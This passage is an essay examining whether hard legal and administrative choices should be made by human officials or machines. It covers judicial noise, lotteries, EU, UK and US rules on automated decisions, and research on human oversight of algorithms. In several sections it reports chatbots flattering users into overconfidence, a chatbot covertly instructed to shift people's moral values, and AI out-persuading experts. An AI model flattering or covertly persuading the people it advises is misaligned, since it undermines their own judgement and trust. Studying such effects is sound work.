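Cox concludes that the demand for a true explanation gives no reason to prefer human judges. But Judge Mann believes his case has a right answer and that he can't tell what it is. A judge who thought two rulings were on a par could say so and explain which consideration she had decided to favour. Her explanation would be accurate and wouldn't undermine the ruling, provided the law really did leave the matter open. So people may be able to explain their hard choices more honestly than their guesses, though Cox notes that judges who admit to uncertainty suffer for it.

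### A judgement from someone who can grasp the case

The remaining argument concerns the person whom the state judges, and Tasioulas illustrates it with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens discusses the illness with the patient and his friends, learns from them, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Tasioulas thinks a good trial resembles the second consultation. The parties argue about what they did and what the law required, and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered their arguments. The judge and the parties exercise the same capacity to reason. Tasioulas calls this reciprocity, and a jury extends it to ordinary citizens.

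Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, mentions a related argument by Tania Sourdin and Richard Cornes that machines lack empathy and so could not respond as well as humans could to the emotions behind a case. This seems especially relevant to hard choices, because judges deciding whether to separate a mother from her son have to weigh losses that they could suffer themselves.

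Volokh objects that only results matter. He proposes a legal version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if its opinions persuade a panel of expert lawyers at least as often as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas answers that people often care how someone reaches a decision. His example is choosing a life partner, which most people want to do themselves even if a wise parent would choose better. He is right about marriage, but the example doesn't carry over to courts, where a defendant never gets to choose her own sentence but can reasonably want a hearing.

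Human officials don't always give people a hearing. Aziz Huq, a law professor whose work Cox discusses, points out that an administrator can treat people as numbers just as a machine can. Officials may also be unavailable. Tasioulas reports a backlog of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Someone who must wait ten years for an understanding judge has no hearing in the meantime, and might reasonably prefer a machine's decision next week with a right to appeal to a person.

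The best-known failures of automated decisions support that right of appeal, but they weren't hard choices. Cox describes two women who needed somebody to get the facts right. Catherine Taylor was refused federal housing help after an automated background check wrongly flagged her file, which was corrected when a conscientious official looked at it. Tammy Dobbs's care was cut in half because an algorithm ignored one of her health conditions.

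### When officials choose differently

The most serious argument against leaving hard choices to officials is that different officials will make them differently. If two people in the position of Sartre's student choose differently, neither wrongs the other. But suppose two defendants commit the same crime in the same circumstances. One judge commits to deterrence and imposes two years in prison, and another commits to rehabilitation and imposes probation. Each choice may be rational on Chang's theory, yet the first defendant is in prison rather than on probation only because of which judge heard the case.

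The argument runs as follows:

1. A government should treat like cases alike.
2. In a hard choice, more than one answer is acceptable.
3. Officials who decide case by case will therefore give different answers in like cases, even if none of them makes a mistake.
4. To avoid this, the government should settle the choice once in a public rule, which a machine can apply without variation, or give everyone the same chance in a lottery.

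Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation in judgements "noise". Tasioulas explains that they distinguish three forms. Occasion noise is variation in the same judge's decisions from day to day because of something irrelevant, such as a defeat for her football team. Level noise is variation in how harsh judges are on average. Pattern noise is variation in which cases they treat harshly. In their most striking example, one judge in the American asylum system admitted 5% of the applicants randomly assigned to him and another admitted 88%. Sunstein points out that an algorithm would give the same applicant the same answer in January as in June, though he accepts that it could be wrong every time.

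Such variation may reflect error, or it may reflect several acceptable answers. Tasioulas separates decisions that break the law from decisions that differ within a range the law leaves open, perhaps because its terms are vague or the relevant values are incommensurable. He thinks the first kind clearly violate the rule of law. He finds it less clear that an offender has grounds for complaint if her sentence was within the permitted range but an identical offender got a lighter one. He also denies that discretion is noisy in itself, because variation is justified when it results from judges departing from a rule for good reasons.

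The asylum figures are too far apart to be explained as reasonable disagreement. If the two judges had decided the same 100 applications at those rates, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of them. Refugee law sets a standard that an applicant either meets or doesn't. If each application had a right answer, at least 83 of the judges' 200 decisions would have been wrong. A two-month difference between prison sentences is much easier to accept as reasonable disagreement.

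To help tell whether judges differ arbitrarily or because they have committed to different views, researchers could give them the same file twice, some months apart. A judge whose answer changes for no reason she can name hasn't committed to either answer. Two judges who disagree, but who each give the same answer both times and can explain what they give more weight to, may hold different acceptable views. Kahneman and his colleagues would call their disagreement noise if it were unwanted in the legal system. Measuring the variation can't settle whether the disagreement is desirable, because that is a question about values.

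Even when variation in sentencing is acceptable, a defendant can complain that nothing about her explains why her sentence was longer than someone else's, though she can't show that it was too long. Defenders of human decisions can reply that the institution should make the commitment instead of each judge. An appeal court or a sentencing council could publicly commit to one priority for judges to follow. This seems right, but it gives up most of the case for human decisions, because once the institution has committed, people are needed to apply the rule only if they apply it better than a machine would.

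Treating like cases alike also means treating unlike cases differently. If a rule leaves out a feature that matters, a machine applying it will treat two very different people the same way, which is also unequal treatment. The case for rules is therefore strongest where officials see thousands of similar cases and have learned which features matter.

### Lotteries

A lottery treats people equally in another way, by giving them the same chance. Hospitals could use one if two patients had equally strong claims to the last bed. The philosopher Jon Elster suggested in *Solomonic Judgements* (1989) that if both parents are fit, a coin toss might sometimes be a better way to settle custody than a long court battle, which can itself harm the child.

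But equal chances aren't enough to make a decision fair. The asylum applicants already had equal chances, because the system assigned them to judges at random. They complained that the result depended so little on the strength of their claims. A lottery is fair only after someone has considered the claims and found no adequate reason to prefer one, so it can replace the final choice but not the assessment of the claims.

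Lotteries also suit scarce goods better than punishments. If a hospital has one bed and two patients who need it, one must go without. But a court that thinks one year and two years in prison are both acceptable for two identical offenders can give both of them one year instead of drawing lots. A public rule that judges should choose the milder of two unranked sentences would treat offenders equally without a lottery, though adopting it would itself be a commitment to leniency.

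### A sentence taken apart

Goodman lists the length of a criminal sentence among the big decisions that AI already informs. Such a decision can involve a hard choice as well as other kinds of questions. Suppose a judge is choosing between a year in prison and two years of supervised unpaid work for a woman who stole $40,000 from her employer. She has repaid half, says she is sorry, and is raising an eight-year-old son alone.

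| Question | What kind of question it is | What could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How much did she take? | A fact about the past | Bank records and witnesses |
| Which sentences does the law allow? | Interpretation of the law | Statutes and earlier cases |
| How likely is she to steal again after each sentence? | Prediction | Data on similar offenders |
| How would her son fare while she was in prison? | Prediction | Research on prisoners' children, and a social worker's report |
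| Is she really sorry? | A fact that is difficult to establish | Her conduct since the theft, and hearing her speak |
| How much should her punishment count against her son's interests? | Possibly a hard choice | Deliberation, and then a commitment by someone with authority |

Suppose a program predicts that a woman convicted of theft has a 12% chance of stealing again after prison and a 10% chance after unpaid work. If protecting the public were all that mattered, the judge could choose unpaid work. But the judge may also think that a serious breach of trust deserves prison.

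She can apply the small-improvement test by imagining a prison term one week shorter. She may judge this better than the full year, because the boy would have his mother back sooner, but no better than unpaid work. If she also thinks the full year is neither better nor worse than unpaid work, then either the two sentences are unranked for her or she is merely unsure how they compare. If they are unranked, more accurate predictions wouldn't settle the choice.

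A legislature could settle the conflict for every court by telling judges to avoid prison for anyone raising a young child alone, if the law allows another sentence. Mothers in the same position would then be treated alike, and citizens would know whom to blame if they disliked the policy. But suppose one mother's son has lived with his grandmother since he was two, although official records still list the mother as his only carer. The reason for the rule would not apply to her. A program that relied on the records would keep her out of prison anyway, whereas a judge with the power to depart from the rule could ask about the grandmother and explain why the case was different.

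The judge's power to depart from the rule brings back some of the variation that the rule was meant to remove. Requiring her to publish her reasons would limit that variation, because a court of appeal could check whether the grandmother made the case relevantly different or the judge disliked the policy.

### What the law requires

The best-known legal protection against decisions by machine is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly agreed to it, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must at least let the person ask for a human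 to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 harder to avoid. In *SCHUFA*, in December 2023, the court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender draws strongly on. The agency had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025, a phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

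Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include many in policing, asylum, public benefits and the courts. The Act's preamble adds that AI may support judges but that people must make the final decision. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for systems used in listed fields such as these, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

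The United Kingdom relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations fully automate most decisions that significantly affect a person, provided that they inform her and let her respond, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

The United States has no general federal right to a human decision, but it has many narrower rules:

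- In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. As Cox notes, the program's developer kept its method of calculating scores secret.
- A Virginia law of 2025 allows AI to inform decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, but the responsible official has to make them.
- California requires a doctor or another licensed health professional to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, so an insurer can't refuse it on that ground by software alone.
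- A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to arrange human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also offer appeals and seek feedback from the public where appropriate.

These rules apply when a decision has serious effects, uses sensitive data or belongs to a listed field, whether or not it is a hard choice. Article 22, for example, covers a bank's refusal of a loan even if the bank only has to predict whether the customer would repay it, but does not cover a hard choice that has little effect on anyone.

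The rules also mostly concern decisions about individuals, while governments often make the hard choice earlier, when someone sets the weights. A person overseeing a housing program under Article 14 could reject its ranking of one family without learning that someone had chosen how much disability should count relative to overcrowding. Public feedback under the American memorandum comes closer to addressing that choice, because people can comment on the system as a whole. The exception in Article 22 for decisions authorised by law also fits the argument from authority, since it lets a legislature approve an automated policy openly.

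Lawmakers still have good reasons to use stakes. A court can establish that someone lost her home, but it would struggle to establish that two options were on a par, which philosophers dispute even in simple cases such as a choice between desserts. High stakes also justify human review for reasons unrelated to hard choices, as Taylor's and Dobbs's cases show.

### The dispute over a right to a human decision

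Legal scholars disagree about whether people should have a general right to a human decision. Huq argued in 2020 that they should not, and Cary Coglianese has since described the alternative as a right to a *better* decision. As Cox explains their reasoning, people are always involved in a machine's decisions because they chose its data and its goal, so the dispute is about when they should be involved. Defenders of human decisions appeal to dignity, autonomy and freedom from bias, but human officials can also be biased and treat people without dignity. On this view, these values support a right to whichever decision serves them better, whether a person or a well-designed machine makes it.

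Huq made an exception for matters with many "normative shades", such as those courts often face. As Cox points out, this exception rested partly on what machines could not do in 2020. Language models can now write plausible legal opinions, so the exception may not last.

Cox's main reply is that people often don't know which decision would be better. Engineers who choose one goal and build it in are ignoring this uncertainty, and that can be irrational even if they choose the most credible goal. Suppose a court is 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant, but which treats a wrong ruling as a minor mistake. A rival theory, with the remaining 10%, favours the plaintiff and treats a ruling for the defendant as a disaster. If a minor mistake counts as 1 and a disaster as 100, the expected cost of each ruling is:

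For the defendant: 0.1 × 100 = 10

For the plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

A machine that followed only the more credible theory would rule for the defendant and run a far greater risk. The calculation assumes that the two theories measure mistakes on the same scale, and Cox warns that they often don't.

Cox writes about uncertainty, which exists even if every case has a right answer. If some options are unranked, the argument for a right to a better decision has a further weakness, because none of the acceptable answers is better than the others. This doesn't create a right to a human decision, since a machine could still be better at every other part of the decision, such as finding the facts, predicting the consequences and applying the same rule to everyone.

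Cox suggests asking how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice, instead of asking whether a human or a machine should decide. Someone planning meals can fix a menu for the week or order each dish separately. A machine built around a fixed goal commits its owners to many choices at once, like the weekly menu. That suits driving, where even people need rules such as not swerving for squirrels. The squirrel rule works badly for kangaroos, which are dangerous to hit, but it may still be worth having if squirrels are far more common.

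Cox argues that courts are different because confronting difficult cases may be part of their purpose, and because a new case can show that a principle everyone had accepted has unacceptable results. Cox has no general answer to how much courts should decide at once. The sentencing example suggests deciding the priority broadly and the exceptions narrowly, but that works only if exceptions are rare enough for judges to give them proper attention.

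### AI in public office

So far, judges have mostly used AI to inform their work. Avery reports that Lord Justice Birss, of the English Court of Appeal, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put its summary in a judgment. He already knew the answer, so he could check the summary. In the United States, Judge Kevin Newsom has asked language models what key terms mean. Cox describes a 2025 case in which Judge Deahl, of the District of Columbia's Court of Appeals, used ChatGPT to test his intuitions about what is common knowledge. A colleague wrote that this was "no delegation of decision-making".

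Cox thinks language models could also help judges with questions of value, by pointing out flaws in an argument or principles that will conflict. This could make a judge more aware that a choice is hard. But Cox warns that chatbots tend to flatter their users and make them overconfident, which could make a judge less aware of it.

Albania has given AI a more prominent role, at least in name. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, with the aim of keeping corruption out of government contracts. The official decree made Rama himself responsible for creating and running it, so a person still answers for what it does. Bribes could still tempt the people who maintain the system. Much of procurement consists of checking bids against published criteria, which a machine can do well. But someone has to decide how to weigh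 a bridge's lower price against local jobs or a smaller carbon footprint, and calling the program a minister makes it less clear who made that decision.

On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at the Vatican that granting AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He also said that certain decisions must never be delegated, and that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force need effective, informed and responsible human oversight. He warned that someone whose name goes on a target list or into a border database may become a mere data point.

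His reasons resemble the arguments about answerability and understanding a person's case. In the speech, he also called for institutions to act on them. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that he wanted people to be able to examine and challenge decisions about AI and to get a remedy for harm. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he also repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), Leo and his predecessor, Francis, argued that leaving lethal decisions to algorithms shields politicians and commanders from the moral weight of what they do. By May 2026, 130 states had said they supported a binding treaty to prohibit or regulate such weapons.

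The Pope's principle, like the legal rules, applies to decisions because of what is at stake, in this case life, freedom and force, so it covers far more than hard choices. For example, the decision to kill a man on a target list depends partly on a question of fact, whether he is a combatant. It also depends on whether killing him would justify the danger to the family next door. That may be a hard choice, or the answer may be plainly no. The Pope wants people involved in answering both questions, which is reasonable when a mistake can't be undone.

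His wording leaves open how much they have to do, because overseeing a decision requires less than making it. In his encyclical of May 2026, which Human Rights Watch quotes, he asked for "effective, self-aware and responsible human control" over lethal force. A soldier with 20 seconds to abort a strike that a machine has chosen is overseeing it in some sense, but has little time to find out who lives near the target.

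## Whether consulting people improves hard decisions

A soldier who can abort a strike protects the people near the target only if he looks at the case and is willing to overrule the machine. The argument for consulting hiring committees, judges and patients likewise depends on their contributing some judgement of their own. Researchers have tested how people respond to a machine's advice, but mostly on questions with a right answer, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date.

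Nobody can score the answers to a hard choice for accuracy, because no option is best. Evidence that people make a machine's predictions less accurate therefore doesn't show that they would choose badly between two unranked options. The same studies often record how frequently people depart from a machine's advice, what they pay attention to and whether irrelevant events sway them, and these findings apply better to hard choices. For example, a reviewer who approves recommendations without reading them, even though some are wrong, is unlikely to read more carefully in hard choices, where no recommendation can be wrong.

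### People and machines together

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis in 2024 that covered 106 experiments, most of which did not use generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeat the analysis for generative AI, covering 420 papers. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

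| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If people without AI averaged 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a gain of 0.53 standard deviations would raise their average to 65.3. The second row for 2026 is based on far fewer results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone.

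A person who overrides an accurate program can make its decisions less accurate. Suppose a program is right in 90% of cases and a person in 70%. If she replaces the program's answer with her own in a random fifth of cases, the two together will be right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of cases. That is much better than she would do alone, but worse than the program would do alone.

Whether combining people and AI improves results depends on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 data, the combination outperformed the better of the two by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that losses came in decision-making tasks, while people and AI did well together at creating content. It also notes that experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed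 no clear effect in either direction, but the 2026 results suggest that the problem was not disappearing.

Both meta-analyses measured performance, such as speed, accuracy or creative quality, so their figures are not direct evidence about hard choices. They suggest that people should avoid redoing predictions that a machine makes better. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this analysis was exploratory. In the case of the woman who stole from her employer, it would be sensible for the program to estimate the risk of another theft and for the judge to decide how much the son's interests count.

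### Whether overseers correct errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed program and blame the human reviewer when something goes wrong.

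Some early evidence was more encouraging. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a glitch had made a program show the wrong risk score for some calls. The hotline's workers were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong. This study measured accuracy, and it shows that overseers can catch errors that no one has pointed out to them.

Most of the later evidence concerns bail, where American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in one city who could overrule a program's recommendations. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. About 90% of the judges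 did worse than the program would have done, and most were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to overrule.

This comparison separates predictions from values. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or commit a crime. Angelova and colleagues estimated how many would have done so if the program had chosen which 80 to release. If the estimate is 14, the judge chose less well than the program. A judge with admirable priorities could therefore still be among the 90% who did worse than the program. The study didn't try to answer whether 80 was the right number to release, which depends on how much risk a community should accept to keep people out of jail.

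The same study found that after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release, the less accurate judges released fewer people for a while, but the more accurate judges did not. Such a case may affect how a judge weighs safety against liberty as well as how she estimates risk.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a program's bail recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. But the program alone would have done worse than the judge, especially by demanding cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble if released without it.

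The trial also shows why a judge's frequent agreement with a program is poor evidence that the judge defers to it. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of the cases where the judge saw it, and in 70% of the cases where the judge didn't. The program had changed about one in eighteen decisions, but an auditor who looked only at the first figure might conclude that it was making most of them.

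In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this literature and concluded that AI advice has had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing. They found little sign that judges rely on it too much, and in one study its influence declined over time. Most of the research is American and concerns older statistical tools, which judges may find easier to ignore than a fluent explanation from a language model.

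Other professionals have been less independent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong suggestions supposedly from an AI. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

Hiring is closer to the choices that concern Chang. In an experiment, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory program as one designed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The experiment measured discrimination, which can be wrong even if neither applicant is better. A committee choosing between two such applicants could therefore pass on a program's bias while believing it was using its own judgement.

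The best evidence that consultation can work comes from child protection. In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 children there. For some families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Children in these families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group.

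The teams did this without investigating more families or simply investigating those with high scores. The program had data on a family's history, but only the teams knew what the caller had just alleged. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams using the program did better than it would have done alone, although the researchers couldn't test this directly because no agency would have let the program decide.

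The trial shows that people can use a machine's prediction and still make the decision themselves. Hospital admissions measure the accuracy of those decisions in a broad sense, where a good decision is one that prevents harm. The trial doesn't show whether the teams were right about how many innocent families to disturb in order to protect one child.

### When advice changes what people care about

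A forecast can affect people's priorities as well as their beliefs. Green and Chen tested this with 2,140 members of the public, who made simulated decisions about bail and government loans (*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, 2020). Seeing a risk score changed how heavily participants weighed risk against other aims. In the loan experiment, it made them more cautious, so they gave out less aid.

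This study measured judgement on a question with no agreed answer, since accurate predictions don't determine how much risk a government should take to help people repair their homes. Its result complicates the division of labour suggested above, in which the program estimates the risk and the judge supplies the values. The program may also influence the judge's values, perhaps because risk is the only consideration expressed as a number.

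Algorithmic recommendations can influence decisions separately from the predictions behind them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* stresses that the predictions of risk had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone against a recommendation may expect more blame if the defendant reoffends than a judge who followed one.

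Albright measured what judges decided, not whether their decisions were right. A borderline bail case may well be a hard choice. If so, the person who wrote the policy that turned scores into recommendations had settled many such choices, even though judges still officially made them.

Chatbots can influence moral judgements in a similar way. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an online experiment in which ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma swayed people whether or not it came with an argument. The paper attributes this to the dilemma itself rather than to ChatGPT's skill at arguing. That seems plausible, because someone torn between two options may welcome any reason to stop deliberating. If so, people facing hard choices would be especially easy to influence.

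A chatbot's influence on people's moral views can last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed some with a chatbot instructed to shift their views and others with a neutral one. Their ratings moved in the intended direction only after they talked to the first chatbot, and the shift had grown two weeks later. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and didn't realise that one was trying to persuade them. The sample was small, but the shifts were large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them.

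In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results show what AI can do when it tries to persuade. A well-designed AI adviser wouldn't try to persuade the person consulting it, but that person may have no way of checking whether it is.

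A machine that sways someone between unranked options undermines the purpose of asking her, which for Chang is to have her commit to an option herself, even though she doesn't end up with a worse one. A widely used model with a slight bias toward law could also tip thousands of students into it, whereas a friend who talks a student into law affects only one person's choice.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

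People's answers to moral questions also vary without any advice. Researchers have tested this by asking members of the public the same questions more than once.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs returned in every session, with the patients and their details rearranged to make the pairs harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people, participants went against their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and 12–14% of the time on pairs that divided people.

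In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. In the simplest pairs of patients, seven of the eight facts favoured the same person, while in the most difficult, four favoured each. Participants changed their answers about 6–20% of the time, and more often when more of the facts conflicted. The questions had no correct answers, so both teams measured judgement.

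In the 2024 study, people departed from their more common answer 13% of the time on average, which is too rarely for all of them to have been choosing at random. Each repeated pair came up as many as twenty times. Someone who chose at random every time would depart from her more common answer about 41% of the time on average, not 50%, because whichever patient she happened to choose more often would count as her usual choice. The 13% average could mean that about a third of people chose at random while the rest never varied, or that most people varied a little. Individuals ranged from complete consistency to an even split, so the truth is probably somewhere in between.

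Carelessness doesn't explain the changes well either, because participants took longer to give an unusual answer to one of the disputed pairs (13.7 seconds on average) than to give their usual one (9.1 seconds). But even 13.7 seconds is little time to deliberate about who should get a kidney, so the studies are better evidence of first reactions than of what a committee would conclude after an hour.

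Unstable answers do not necessarily count against human judgement. If two patients are unranked for a person, nothing about them requires her to repeat last week's answer, and she makes no mistake about either by choosing A on Monday and B on Thursday. In both studies, answers were consistent in clear cases and inconsistent in hard ones, as we would expect from someone who judges well and picks arbitrarily when her judgement does not settle the choice.

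The same pattern would appear if she thought the patients equal or was unsure. Boerstler and colleagues found that answers varied more when a person's estimated priorities gave the two patients similar scores, and they mention indifference as a possible reason. The small-improvement test could help distinguish equal patients from unranked ones, but the studies didn't include it, and participants had to name a patient even if they couldn't decide.

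People sometimes change their answers for a reason. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), one participant said that the number of hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter. While thinking aloud about a later pair of patients, the same person began to treat working hours as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Counting this as inconsistency would treat a reasoned change of mind as a fault. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied more and more on a single factor over the sessions. They point out that these people may have worked out what they cared about or may have been getting tired, and that a record of their choices isn't enough to tell which.

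Patients have the strongest grounds to object when a reviewer's answers change from day to day. Boerstler and colleagues observe that the people who need the kidney care who gets it, even if the person choosing is indifferent. If a reviewer chose patient A but would have chosen patient B on another day, then A got the kidney because of the day, much as a defendant's sentence can depend on the judge. A hospital willing to leave such cases to chance could at least hold an open lottery.

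Unstable answers are also a problem for machines that learn from people. Keswani and colleagues trained programs to predict each participant's choices. One type had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the participants with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable, and its predictions for the least stable group usually got worse over time. A designer who questions people only once will mistake some of their passing reactions for priorities. This counts much less against human judgement than against asking one person once, because people can also notice that their answers have changed and decide which one to stand by.

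### When consultation is more than a formality

The Colorado teams worked under unusually good conditions. One member read the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score. The team was free to ignore the score, and the members took notes and talked until they all agreed. Teams in the control group worked the same way but without the score, so the trial can't show which of these features mattered. Other studies suggest why each might.

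Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green as saying that overseers often have many cases to review and little time. The Colorado teams had only minutes for each family, which was evidently enough to use facts that the program lacked. Weighing one value against another may take longer. But more time isn't sufficient, since participants in the kidney study took longer when they gave the answers they chose less often.

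*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may overrule a system, train on cases where it is wrong, and suffer no career penalty for overruling it, even if their employer measures how many cases they complete. Voters can also put pressure on overseers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Answering to the public can therefore make officials less willing to use their own judgement without making them more accurate. Asking them to explain their reasons to a court of appeal would probably have less of this effect.

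Albright's judges and ChatGPT's users both moved towards advice that gave them no new facts. A hiring committee could avoid some of this influence by looking at how the applicants differ and writing down which quality matters more for the post before seeing any recommendation from a machine. The Colorado tool made no recommendations. It predicted what might happen to a child, and the team decided what to do. None of these studies tested the order directly, and Green and Chen's results suggest that even a prediction without a recommendation can shift people's priorities, so this precaution would reduce the problem without removing it.

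Written reasons help to distinguish a change of mind from a whim. If a committee preferred productivity in March and teamwork in June, its notes could show that five people it hired in between had worked badly together. Grimon and Mills used the Colorado teams' notes to work out how the score had helped, and found signs that it drew attention to family structure and recent changes at home. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which concerns public services, recommends recording who justifies a system's assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It also points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers. Even good notes on flagged cases don't help with a hard choice that the system never flagged.

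People can write down a respectable reason for a decision they made by following the machine, so an organisation also needs to check what its reviewers contribute. It can't score their answers to hard choices, but it can vary the advice they receive. Suppose a company gives comparable committees the same practice file on two unranked applicants, P and Q, and tells half of them that the machine recommends P and the other half that it recommends Q. If 60% of the committees choose P in both halves, the advice made no difference overall. If 90% choose P when told the machine recommends P, but only 10% do when told it recommends Q, the committees are mostly repeating the advice.
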